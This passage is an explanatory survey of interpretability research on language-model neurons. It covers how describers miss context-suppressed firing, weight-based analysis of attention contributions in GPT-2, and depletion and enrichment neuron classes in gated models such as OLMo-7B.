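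In a few examples, context affected whether a neuron fired. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it didn't fire on days unless they followed the word "on". It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The simplest interpretation is that "on" provides input the neuron needs, so it is silent elsewhere because that input is missing, not because the context contradicts the keyword. Another neuron, whose explanation started with the word "most", fired in a sentence about "most people" but not in one about "the most talented artist". Both uses of "most" are ordinary, and so many other words differ between the sentences that the pair can't show what made the difference.

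Using GPT-3.5 to write the sentences may also affect the results. Asked for a sentence containing "bank", a language model will probably write about money. The invented neuron from earlier sections would not fire in nearly all such sentences, so the explanation "bank" would fail badly, even though every top example in a corpus contains the word. A large gap between a neuron's activity on its top examples and on ordinary made-up sentences could therefore suggest that it responds to unusual uses of a word. Huang and colleagues did not look for this pattern. Like Voita and colleagues, they counted any activation above zero as firing, so their test would miss partial suppression.

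Huang and colleagues used an intervention test to check whether the model uses a neuron in the way its explanation implies. Suppose the explanation is "years". Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers would run the model on this text but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from this neuron, the answer should change to 2001. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's answer as predicted.

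They then swapped whole groups of neurons with related explanations. On most tasks, groups chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as random groups of the same size, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better than random. Groups chosen because they fired only on the relevant tokens had a much larger effect. So the failure is partly due to GPT-4's explanations, since directly counting which words activate a neuron was a better guide to its role.

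None of these tasks suited a contradiction explanation, which needs a task where the right continuation depends on whether a word has its usual meaning. The researchers could then take the neuron's activation from "bank" in a text about rivers, insert it at "bank" in a text about money, and see whether the model became less likely to continue with financial words.

### Why firing on opposite words is a different failure

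Huang and colleagues used minimal pairs to examine one Type II error, in a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They took sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and replaced the adjective with an opposite, here "drastic". The neuron fired about as strongly on adjectives for big or major changes as on those for small or minor ones. Of the 100 explanations with Type II errors that they read, at least six involved opposites, including "below" for a neuron that also fired on "above".

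The neuron apparently responds to how big or important something is, without distinguishing one end of the scale from the other. It fires equally well on "drastic" and "negligible". Its firing on "drastic" is the opposite of what GPT-4's explanation predicts, but this is not evidence that it detects contradictions, because nothing in the sentence about the pandemic makes a drastic impact surprising.

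This insensitivity to meaning is a different failure from suppression by context and needs the opposite correction. In the antonym pairs, the word changes while the context stays almost the same, and the neuron fires when the explanation predicts it won't. The explanation is therefore too narrow, and a broader keyword explanation, such as "adjectives for the size of a change", would fix it. Under suppression, the explanation is too broad because it predicts firing on a word even in contexts where the neuron does not fire. No list of words can fix this, since the neuron fires on the same word in other contexts.

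### Changing the word and the context separately

A test that can separate the explanations has two halves. In one, the researcher keeps the word and changes the context. For example:

- "She wanted to deposit her wages, so she headed for the **bank**"
- "She wanted to stretch her legs, so she headed for the **bank**"
- "She wanted to moor her canoe, so she headed for the **bank**"

The topic has to come before "bank" to affect the neuron's activation on that word. The last few words before "bank" are the same in each text, so they can't explain a difference in activation.

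In the other half, the researcher keeps the context and changes the word, replacing "bank" with "office" or "shore" in each sentence. The table below gives the predictions of four explanations. It also includes a text about an aircraft going into a steep bank, which uses the third sense of the word from the first section.

| Explanation | "Bank", money | "Bank", neutral | "Bank", river | "Bank", aircraft | "Shore", river |
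|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" in any context | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "Bank" without its usual meaning | Silent | Weak or silent | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| A river's edge | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| "Bank" with support from river words | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |

All four explanations predict that the neuron will fire at "bank" in the river text. The keyword explanation can be distinguished from the other three by changing the context. Replacing "bank" with another word shows whether the neuron detects river edges or needs both "bank" and words about rivers.

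Recording the sums as well as the activations would show the effect of context even where the neuron doesn't fire. At "office", which adds nothing to the sum, the invented neuron with its bias of −2 has a sum of −5 in the money text and −2 in the neutral one. Both activations are zero, but the sums show that talk about money lowers the neuron's input by 3, as it does at "bank".

No published study appears to have run both halves of this test on the same neurons at scale, though some have run parts of it. Huang and colleagues used antonym pairs to change the word while keeping the context, but their detailed comparison covers one neuron. Experiments described earlier kept the word and changed the context, comparing "security" after "social" with "security" after other words, and comparing different senses of "bank". OpenAI's collection also links to a list called "Neurons sensitive to truncation".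 Cutting off all the text before a word is a crude way to change its context, because it can't show which part of that text affected the neuron.

The test needs little computing. With four contexts, two words and 20 versions of each, it takes 160 short texts per neuron. At 15 tokens per text, testing the 1,700 or so well-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL would take about 4 million tokens, slightly more than the 60,000 excerpts that Bills and colleagues used contain. Writing the texts is harder, because someone has to establish what each word usually means, then find contexts that support that meaning and others that rule it out. This is fairly easy for "bank" but much harder for "the" or a fragment such as "ab".

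### Whether newer describers use silent examples

Describers have improved since 2023, but most still work only from text on which the neuron fires. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, their system wrote 25 candidate descriptions based on 10 to 20 top examples and kept the one with the best score. In a sample of 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those by a human expert. The scoring used 20 top examples and five random sequences, which were included to penalize descriptions that are too broad. But as with GPT-2, a random sequence is unlikely to contain "bank". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people who use the descriptions to adjust a model's behavior also need to know the "related contexts where it is not relevant".

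The Llama neurons are gated, however, and Choi and colleagues described the strongest positive and the strongest negative activations separately. One neuron had negative activations in text about places in the northwestern United States, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and positive ones in text that mentioned the "eastern sierra" or the "east coast". For some gated neurons, reading the two descriptions together could reveal an effect of context. The gated neuron invented in the first section would have the negative description "*bank*, in texts about money" and the positive description "*bank*, in texts about rivers". A neuron that goes silent in the money text would get no such negative description.

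Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness with *NeuronScope*: a single description can't fit a neuron with several unrelated meanings. GPT-4o writes a rough explanation from the neuron's highest activations and splits it into separate conditions. The system then groups similar conditions and refines one description per group, in up to five rounds. They tested it on about 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models and found an average of roughly two to five meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Refinement raised the average score by 0.04 to 0.10.

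NeuronScope can put "bank" and "shore" into different groups, but it doesn't look for uses of "bank" that fail to activate the neuron. During refinement, GPT-4o receives the earlier descriptions and their scores, but not the passages where those descriptions were wrong. It can still make strong claims about context. According to one description of a Llama neuron, the name "Rolla", a town in Missouri, activates it "in any part of the text". According to another, the neuron responds to the name of any town, "irrespective of context, language, or script". These are strictly keyword explanations, and checking them would require texts in which the names appear but the neuron might not fire.

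*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a word needs context to activate a feature. Features here are the units of a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper's method, WeightLens, first uses the weights to find tokens that should activate a feature, then runs each token through the model and keeps those that do. If a feature responds to a token only in context, WeightLens gives it no description based on that token.

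This tests only the neutral context. If we treat the invented neuron as a feature and set its bias to −2, "bank" by itself gives an activation of 2, so WeightLens would accept "bank" as a description even though the neuron doesn't fire on the word in texts about money. With a bias of −4, "bank" by itself gives zero, and WeightLens would reject the description. So the method can detect when a word needs support from its context, but not when context suppresses a word that would activate the feature by itself.

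The companion method, CircuitLens, covers features that depend on context. It samples 100 activations across the whole range of strengths and traces which earlier tokens contributed most to each one through attention. A describer then receives only those tokens and the one that activated the feature. This is better for finding context that helps a feature fire. But if context suppresses the feature completely, there is no activation to trace, so the description would leave out the words that suppressed it.

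A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, found that the most common way to score descriptions is still to predict activations with another language model. They note that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description. They also describe newer tests that compare examples of a concept with "distractor" examples, and recommend stress tests in adversarial or unfamiliar contexts. For a keyword explanation, the most useful distractor would be the keyword itself in a context that might silence the neuron.

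A few recent methods come closer to this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features. It uses 50 random texts on which the feature is inactive, plus up to 50 harder ones on which it is also inactive but another feature with a similar output vector fires. Some of the harder texts may well contain the keyword, though the selection doesn't require it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generates new text from a description and measures whether the feature fires. One feature had been described as "third-person singular verbs", but text generated from that description didn't activate it. The feature actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles, so both the word and the context had to be right.

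Few describers cover a neuron's effect on the model's output. *ADAG* (2026) has a language model describe which text activates a neuron and, in a separate step, which continuations the neuron makes more or less likely, on a scale from −10 to 10. The second description could record that a neuron suppresses certain continuations.

The closest method to a describer built around silent examples comes from image research. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs each image that strongly activates a neuron with a similar image that activates it only weakly, and bases the label on the difference. A text version could pair each top example with a passage that contains the same word but doesn't activate the neuron.

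## How surrounding words raise or lower a neuron's activation

Testing a neuron on controlled text can show that surrounding words about money lower its input at "bank", but not how much each word contributes or how that word's influence reaches the neuron. In the first layer of a small model, a researcher can work out both almost entirely from the weights. Gibson did this for GPT-2 Small and found neurons whose activation some surrounding words raise and others lower.

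### From attention to a score for every word

An attention head gives each token so far a weight, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position to its lookup vector, so the weight depends both on where the token is and on what it is. Gibson showed that these two influences approximately multiply:

attention to a token = (position weight × content weight) / total

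The total, called the softmax denominator, sums the same products over all the tokens so far. Dividing by it makes the head's attention add up to 1. For the heads Gibson studied, this approximation typically puts about 5% of the attention on the wrong tokens.

The position weights describe where a head would attend if every token were identical. Some of the 12 heads in the first layer concentrate on the last few tokens, some spread their attention almost evenly over the whole text, and others have weights that fall off slowly with distance. Gibson used six heads from this last group.

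The total is the main obstacle, because it depends on every token in the text. But the position weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the content weights, and an average over many tokens doesn't vary much. Suppose a head gives common words such as "of" a content weight of 2 and all other words a weight of 1. If about half the words in a passage are common, a head that attends broadly will have a total close to 1.5, while a head that attends to only three tokens could have a total anywhere from 1 to 2.

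Gibson therefore recorded the totals on one "calibration text" with a typical share of common words, and used them for all other texts. With the totals fixed, each token has a fixed effect on each neuron, apart from its distance:

context part ≈ sum of (position weight × token's contribution to the neuron)

Gibson calculated a token's contribution to a neuron by passing the token's lookup vector through the weights of the six heads, then taking the dot product of the result with the neuron's input weights. Doing this for every token in the model's vocabulary gives about 50,000 numbers per neuron.

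The formula ignores word order except for distance. "The bank gave her a loan" and "the bank refused her a loan" would have nearly the same effect on a later word, unless "gave" and "refused" contribute very differently. These heads can therefore supply a neuron with information about the topic or style of a text, but not about what a sentence asserts.

### A neuron that compares British and American English

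Gibson looked for neurons with at least 20 tokens whose contributions were large in either direction. The cutoff left at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, and most of their lists pointed to a recognizable topic or style. The clearest example for push-pull is neuron 704, which fires on British and other Commonwealth English. These are some of the tokens with the largest contributions:

| Kind of token | Raises the neuron's input | Lowers it |
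|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "colour", "centre", "defence" | "color", "center", "defense" |
| Place | "London", "Sydney", "Wales" | "Texas", "Seattle", "Oregon" |
| Other vocabulary | "whilst", "BBC", "NHS" | "gotten", "GOP", "baseball" |

The spellings are the best evidence because "colour" and "color" mean the same thing, so their opposite effects can't come from the topic. The neuron didn't fire on the calibration text, so Gibson found it without any examples of its activity.

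The neuron's strongest activations would have been misleading. According to *positional kernels of attention heads*, a longer post on the same method, they are mostly on price lists full of "£" signs, and some automated methods label the neuron as a finance neuron. Price lists activate it so strongly because the formula adds up the contributions of all the tokens. If the heads spread their attention evenly over 50 tokens, each token would have a position weight of 0.02, and a token with a contribution of +5 would add only 0.1 to the neuron's input. Twenty "£" signs would add 2, which is more than ordinary British prose is likely to add, since most of its words are the same in both varieties of English.

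The contributions also show whether context lowers a silent neuron's input or merely fails to raise it, which recorded activations do not show. American words have clearly negative contributions to neuron 704, so an American text lowers the neuron's input as well as failing to supply British evidence. To measure the size of this effect, a researcher should compare these contributions with that of an ordinary token rather than with zero, because attention to one token leaves less for the others.

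Another neuron in the post, neuron 1121, gets about +1 from tokens containing an opening bracket and about −1 from tokens containing a closing bracket. Its context part is roughly a count of the brackets still open, with nearby brackets counting for more.

Most of the neurons don't seem to have two meaningful sides like this. Gibson had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, label the lists and leave out the most negative tokens when they looked generic. It left them out for neurons about motor racing, photography and legal language. Some of those negative contributions may be noise from concepts that share neurons.

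### How well the sum predicts the real contribution

To check the approximation, Gibson put "the" at each position in turn, ran the real model and measured what the six heads contributed to each neuron's input. Over 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between predicted and real contributions was 0.9485, and the median unexplained share of variance was 0.1426.

If the predictions had the right average and scale, a correlation of 0.9485 would leave about 10% of the variance unexplained. The actual figure is 14%, which suggests that the average, the scale or both are slightly off. Gibson does report a small systematic bias in some neurons, without explaining it. Both figures measure how well the method predicts the contribution of the six heads, not how well it predicts whether a neuron fires, which also depends on the current word, its bias term and the other six heads.

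The largest known errors come from texts with an unusual share of common words. On the Bible, the method consistently underestimates the context part for a neuron that fires on religious text. On computer code, two of the heads have totals far from their usual values. In the invented example above, a text with only 30% common words would have a total of 1.3, so using 1.5 instead would make that head's contributions about 13% too small. For prose with a typical share of keywords, the post estimates the error at no more than about 25% for the worst heads.

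Errors of this kind affect the size of an effect more than its direction. A wrong total makes every contribution from one head too large or too small, but it can't change a contribution's sign. The sign of the combined contribution could change only if the heads' contributions for a token had opposite signs and nearly canceled out. The split between British and American words is therefore probably more reliable than any single number in the list.

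### What would change with "bank" as the current word

Gibson's calculations keep the current word fixed as "the", which creates no expectation that an American or a British text could contradict. Neuron 704 therefore shows push-pull between two kinds of context rather than between a word and its context. A neuron that responds to the style of a text might not depend much on the current word.

Repeating the analysis with "bank" would require new totals from the calibration text, because a head's attention depends partly on the current word. The researcher would then look for neurons that get a large positive input from "bank" itself and read their lists of contributions. If "loan" and "deposit" made strongly negative contributions, the contradiction explanation would be a candidate for that neuron. Negative contributions from "canoe" and "shore" would instead suggest that the neuron detects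 the financial sense. If all four words contributed about as much as an ordinary token, the keyword explanation would hold, at least for the part of the context that these heads supply.

The calculation might be less accurate for "bank" than for "the". Head 10, one of the six, also attends strongly to earlier copies of the current word, so its total could depend on how often "bank" has already appeared. Gibson's six heads don't include any that attend mainly to the last few tokens, but in a phrase like "river bank" the most useful clue is the word right before "bank".

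Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that pick up such clues in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. They measured how much attention went from "lamb" to the word before it in sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". One head in the smaller model gave that word 76% of its attention on average. When the researchers put "kind of" between the clue and the noun, or used a verb as the clue, the smaller model's heads became unreliable, while several in the larger model still attended to the clue. Disabling the identified heads made both models worse at separating the senses, especially the smaller one. A version of Gibson's analysis for content words would have to include heads like these, but Rivière and Trott did not trace their effect on individual neurons.

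No published study appears to have repeated the weight calculation with a content word. The closest is *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, which instead measured neurons' activations on 407 ambiguous words in sentences that used them in different senses. It selected the GPT-2 neurons that fired most consistently and specifically on each word. For 67.3% of them, the average activations for two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation, and for only 0.1% by more than two. This favors the keyword explanation for those neurons, but the selection mostly excludes neurons that context silences, as with the token detectors in OPT. The measure also ignores the sign of the difference, so it can't show whether the usual sense raised or lowered the activation.

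The same study suggests that strong effects of context are unlikely in the first layer. It compared how similar the neurons' activations were when the same word had different meanings and when different words had the same meaning. The advantage of sharing a word fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers of GPT-2, on a scale where 1 means that the word accounts for all the similarity.

### Heads that activate a particular neuron

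In an earlier study, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) traced how attention influences neurons at the other end of the model. They studied "next-token neurons", whose output weights closely match the vector of one token, so that firing makes that token more likely to come next. For each of these neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they found the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly. They then measured how much every earlier attention head contributed to the neuron's input on each prompt by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights.

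Different heads sometimes activated the same neuron in different contexts. One head contributed to the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in texts about rankings, like "debuted at number one", and from another in texts about phone or passport numbers. These heads supply context that makes the neuron's word likely to come next.

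The examples are clearer than the overall results. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of when each head was active, then used that explanation to classify new prompts. Its average score was 0.575 for next-token neurons in GPT-2 Large and 0.558 for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Disabling a head reduced the token's probability more on prompts where the head had been active, but the changes were small.

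Neo and colleagues could not have found suppression with this design, because they used only prompts on which the neuron fired strongly and counted a head as active only if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average. The same dot product is negative when a head lowers a neuron's input, so a similar search for heads far below the average, on prompts where "number" would be plausible but the neuron does not fire, would test for suppression directly. Neo and colleagues also suggest studying these neurons when their token is unlikely to come next.

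### Beyond the first layer

Gibson's method becomes harder to apply after the first layer, because the stream at each position no longer depends only on one token and its position. The second layer of GPT-2 Small also has many broad heads, according to the post, so a similar sum may work there. The method is also harder to apply to many newer models because they use rotary position embeddings. These rotate the vectors that determine attention, and the angle of rotation depends on position. A head could then give one word more attention than another at some positions and less at others, so a word would no longer have a single content weight.

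Studies of idioms suggest that the missing layers matter. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) found that in Google's Gemma 2-2B, information moved between the words of "a piece of cake" in the first three layers, and the meaning "easy" emerged only in the next two. Few parts of the model worked against the figurative meaning, and their effect was weak.

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh et al., 2025) tested idioms such as "kick the bucket" after sentences that supported either the figurative or the literal meaning. In a small Llama model, disabling early MLP layers at the idiom reduced the paper's score for figurative continuations by up to 0.62 after a figurative context, but only 0.33 after a literal one. The paper concludes that a literal context suppresses the figurative meaning from the earliest layers. The drop may also be smaller because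 figurative continuations are already less likely after a literal context, so their probability has less room to fall.

Attention can also weaken the representation of a word's meaning without involving a neuron. *How Language Models Process Negation* found that attention outputs in the middle layers weakly suppressed words related to the negated one, such as "European" for "Europe", although this suppression mattered less than constructing the negated answer. A later neuron that reads the "Europe" direction would then receive less input, even if its weights did not encode negation.

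For individual neurons in later layers, the method in *ADAG* is the closest substitute for Gibson's lists. It calculates how strongly a neuron's activation depends on each token's vector in a particular text, and gives each token a positive or negative share. The researchers applied it to 128 neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on words further back.

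These shares apply to one text at a time, unlike Gibson's lists, and the researchers calculated them on each neuron's 20 strongest examples, where suppression is least likely. The method also treats each head's attention as fixed, so it leaves out the effect a word has by drawing attention away from another. Even so, applying it to the input of a "bank" neuron in matched texts about money and rivers could show which words lower that input in a modern model.

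## Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

The input weights used so far can show that words about money lower the activation of a "bank" neuron. The neuron's effect on the residual stream once it fires depends on its output weights. A researcher can compare the two sets of weights without running the model on any text. If the output vector points roughly opposite to the input vector, the neuron subtracts the direction that made it fire, which is a form of output-side suppression.

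The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For a neuron with a single input vector, the cosine also determines how firing changes the neuron's own input:

change in w_in · x = activation × length of w_in × length of w_out × cosine

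If both lengths are 1, an activation of 2 and a cosine of −0.6 lower the input by 1.2.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in a footnote that neurons with negative cosines "may also be mechanisms for conditionally deleting information". The deletion is conditional because a neuron deletes something only when it fires. Gerstner and Schütze quote the remark in their 2025 paper and date it to 2022, but in *GLUScope* they credit the idea to the *Mathematical Framework* of 2021.

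### Six classes of gated neuron

The 2025 paper by Gerstner and Schütze turns this remark into a method for gated neurons, which have three weight vectors. Ignoring bias terms, a SwiGLU neuron adds this vector to the stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Here x is the stream after the model has rescaled it. Reversing both w_in and w_out doesn't change the neuron's output, because the two minus signs cancel. But it flips the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out, so that sign carries no information by itself. The method therefore uses the sign of the cosine between w_in and w_out, but only the size of the cosine between w_gate and w_out.

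A cosine counts as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gives six classes. The last column shows each class's share of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Cosine of w_gate and w_out | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Near zero | 34.7% |
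| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Near zero | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | 54.6% |

In a typical depletion neuron, w_gate, w_in and w_out all lie roughly along one line. In a typical conditional depletion neuron, w_in and w_out lie along one line and w_gate is at right angles to it, so the gate sets a separate condition. The shares above include "atypical" neurons, in which w_gate and w_in don't have the expected relation. These atypical neurons make up about 70% of OLMo-7B's few depletion neurons.

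Two random vectors would almost never reach the threshold of 0.5, because in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, like OLMo-7B's, their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero. But an output vector with a cosine of −0.5 has only a quarter of its squared length along the input direction. The rest is in directions that w_in doesn't read, so a neuron can qualify as a depletion neuron and still mostly write something else. Cosines close to −1 hardly ever occur. Gurnee and colleagues found that cosines rarely go beyond ±0.8 in GPT-2, and Gerstner and Schütze later saw much the same in gated models.

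### Depletion and conditional depletion in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has only two directions, finance and river, and the model does no rescaling. The word "bank" carries 3 units of finance in every text. The context adds 3 units of river in a river text, 0 in a neutral text and −1 in a money text.

A depletion neuron could have w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (1, 0) and w_out = (−0.3, 0), where the first number is finance and the second is river. Both w_gate and w_in read finance, and w_out subtracts it. If the input contains 3 units of finance, Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × 3 = 8.6. The neuron then subtracts 0.3 × 8.6 = 2.6 units of finance and leaves 0.4.

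A conditional depletion neuron could have the same w_in and w_out, but a gate that reads the river direction, w_gate = (0, 1). The two neurons then have the following effects on the finance direction:

| Text | Stream at "bank" (finance, river) | Finance left by the depletion neuron | Finance left by the conditional depletion neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | (3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neutral | (3, 0) | 0.4 | 3.0 |
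| Money | (3, −1) | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The depletion neuron removes the financial meaning in every text, much as OPT's token detectors remove their word in any context. The conditional depletion neuron removes it only where the context suggests a river. This class best fits the description "you might expect this, but actually not", because one input vector reads the usual meaning and the other reads the evidence against it.

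In the money text, this neuron *adds* 0.2 units of finance because its gate is slightly negative. Swish returns a small negative number for any negative input, which reverses the neuron's effect. At −1 it returns −0.27, so the activation is −0.27 × 3 = −0.8, and multiplying that by −0.3 gives +0.24. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near an input of −1.3, then rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A strongly negative gate therefore more or less switches the neuron off. If the river direction were at −5, the neuron would add only 0.03.

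A depletion neuron can also raise a meaning while its gate is open. If the river text left finance at −3, the conditional depletion neuron would have an activation of −8.6 and add 2.6 units of finance. With the gate open, depletion moves the stream towards zero along a direction, so whether it makes a word more or less likely depends on which side of zero the stream started on.

### Removal is the minority case

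Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to 12 models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all 12, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Conditional enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers, while depletion neurons appeared mostly in the last few.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers consider representative, 25% of all neurons (and about 50% of those in layers 7 to 11) write to a direction they read. More than 80% of the neurons in that 25% are conditional enrichment neurons, so enrichment, proportional change and both kinds of depletion together account for less than 5% of the model's neurons. Most neurons in the late layers have a slightly negative cosine, which puts the median below zero, but they don't reach the −0.5 needed to count as depletion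 neurons.

The proportions of these neurons vary between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, the next layers have almost none, and a second group appears around layers 11 to 17. Conditional depletion is nearly absent from some models but common in parts of OLMo-1B, where it reaches 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add information related to a concept, such as Dublin when the text mentions Ireland, and that late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. As with the OPT token detectors, this removal is not in itself evidence of a contradiction. The weights can't show whether a depletion neuron is responding to unneeded information or to a contradiction, and Gerstner and Schütze present their explanation as a hypothesis to test in later experiments.

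### A neuron that lowers "again" and one that raises "these"

The same paper examines one OLMo-7B neuron from each of the six classes. The researchers looked only at neurons that strongly affect a small set of tokens, and mostly chose the clearest case in each class. All six neurons come from the last four of the model's 32 layers, so they may not resemble neurons elsewhere.

The depletion neuron is the "again" neuron from earlier sections, 31.9634 (neuron 9,634 in layer 31, the last layer, counting from zero). The cosine between its w_in and w_out is −0.85, which is unusually strong. The 2026 paper reverses the signs of both w_in and w_out, which leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. This is why its positive activations make "again" less likely in the 2025 paper but more likely in the 2026 paper.

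With the 2026 signs, w_out points towards "again", while w_gate and w_in point away from it. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze recorded how often each sign combination occurred in about 20 million tokens, along with the 16 strongest examples of each.

| Gate | w_in · x | Frequency | Effect on "again" | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | Lowers it (activations down to −5.12) | The next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
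| Positive | Positive | 15% together with the row below | Raises it (up to 3.48) | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Positive | See above | Lowers it slightly | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | Raises it (up to 1.58) | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one, as after "once" |

The last row shows sign reversal in a real neuron. After "once", the stream already points somewhat towards "again", so w_gate · x and w_in · x are both negative. A ReLU gate would output zero, but Swish outputs a small negative number. Multiplying that by the negative w_in · x gives a positive activation, so the neuron adds to "again". Since Swish never goes below about −0.28, w_in · x must be −5.7 or lower for the activation to reach 1.58.

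The 2025 paper explains the "meanwhile" cases by saying that the neuron rules out "again" where only a similar word fits, which sounds like contradiction. The 2026 paper says more cautiously that the pattern is not obviously related to "again". The frequencies also call for caution. If the neuron lowers "again" at more than two thirds of all tokens, it must do so in many places where nobody would expect the word. It seems to lower "again" a little by default, more strongly before some adverbs, and to raise it where it would fit, which is nearly the opposite of singling out a plausible word and suppressing it.

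The frequencies also show that predicting activations from weights can be unreliable. The cosine between w_gate and w_in is 0.72, so the two vectors are about 44 degrees apart. If the stream pointed in random directions, the two readings would have opposite signs about 25% of the time. Gerstner and Schütze expected the signs to match in most cases, but they differed at 67.7% of tokens or more, so the stream is evidently far from random along these directions.

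Superposition might explain the cases with no obvious pattern, because the directions of unrelated concepts overlap. The 2025 paper suggests that the residual stream sometimes ends up near "minus *again*" for unrelated reasons, and that the neuron corrects this. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same obstacle to interpreting weights in general, since each neuron contributes to several features, which vary with context.

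Neuron 29.10900 belongs to the conditional depletion class, which looked like the best candidate for a contradiction explanation. Its w_out points towards "these", while its w_in and w_gate point away from it. The w_gate also reads words such as "today" and "nowadays". The neuron fires most strongly when the model's prediction favours a word like "nowadays" but lacks "these". It then *promotes* "these", presumably because "these days" would fit. In the strongest example, social media tools "come and go at the drop of a hat", and "these days" would be a natural continuation, although the actual text has a period.

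By its weights, the neuron removes "minus *these*", so "conditional depletion neuron" is technically the correct class, but a better informal description would be "you might not expect this word, but it would fit". The class is also sensitive to the threshold. The cosine between w_gate and w_out is −0.4992, and at −0.5001 the neuron would have counted as a plain depletion neuron.

### Why GPT-2 and newer models seem to disagree about early layers

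Removal happens late in gated models, unlike in OPT and GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that the GPT-2 neurons whose output opposes their input are mostly in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze concluded that gated models have quite a different internal structure. They also noted that the OPT study didn't compare weights, so its detectors may not be depletion neurons in their sense.

Negative gates may explain much of the difference. *GLUScope* reports that the cosine similarity between a neuron's w_in and w_out has a strong negative correlation with how often its gate is positive. The more a neuron looks like an enrichment neuron, the more often its gate is negative, which reverses its effect. The 2025 classes describe what a neuron does when its gate is positive, which may be rare for some neurons.

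Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured this more directly. They calculated how a small change in the stream would affect what each neuron writes, averaged the result over a sample of tokens, and compared the averaged input direction with w_out. A neuron is "opposed" if the two point in opposite directions on the whole. This measure includes the effects of the gate and rescaling, which a cosine between weights leaves out.

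In the first layer of OLMo-1B, about 0.5% of neurons are opposed when judged by w_in and w_out alone, but about 99.5% are when the measurement includes the gates. Between 4 billion tokens and the end of training, the share of early neurons with a mostly negative gate rose from 18% to 84%, while agreement between the two methods fell from 80% to 17%. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from tokens with a negative gate, agreement rose to 90–92% in every gated model they tested.

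So early neurons in at least one gated model weaken what they read on average, as in GPT-2, even though their weights suggest enrichment. But an average over tokens can hide what a neuron does when it fires strongly. Suppose a neuron's weights suggest enrichment, and Swish returns −0.1 at 90% of tokens, +2 at 3% and zero at the rest. The average is −0.09 + 0.06 = −0.03, so the neuron would count as opposed, although it enriches strongly at the few tokens where its gate is open. Both descriptions could be right, with opposition describing the typical token and enrichment the top examples. Among gated models, the measurements cover only OLMo-1B and some small models, so it is unclear how far they apply to Llama or Gemma.

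The small effects of negative inputs seem to matter in these models. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a small group of neurons that separate similar inputs. They found that much of this separation happens where the input to the activation function is negative, especially in early layers.

Oh and colleagues' results also weaken the link between a negative cosine and contradiction. In the largest GELU model they trained, with 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons had a negative cosine, up from half before training. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, 98.5% did. When so many neurons push back against whatever activates them, doing so can't be a special sign that a word's usual meaning has failed. The researchers leave open why training produces this arrangement. Most of these neurons had little direct effect on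 the next token, and later layers read what they wrote.

### Double checking, and what happens when the checks disagree

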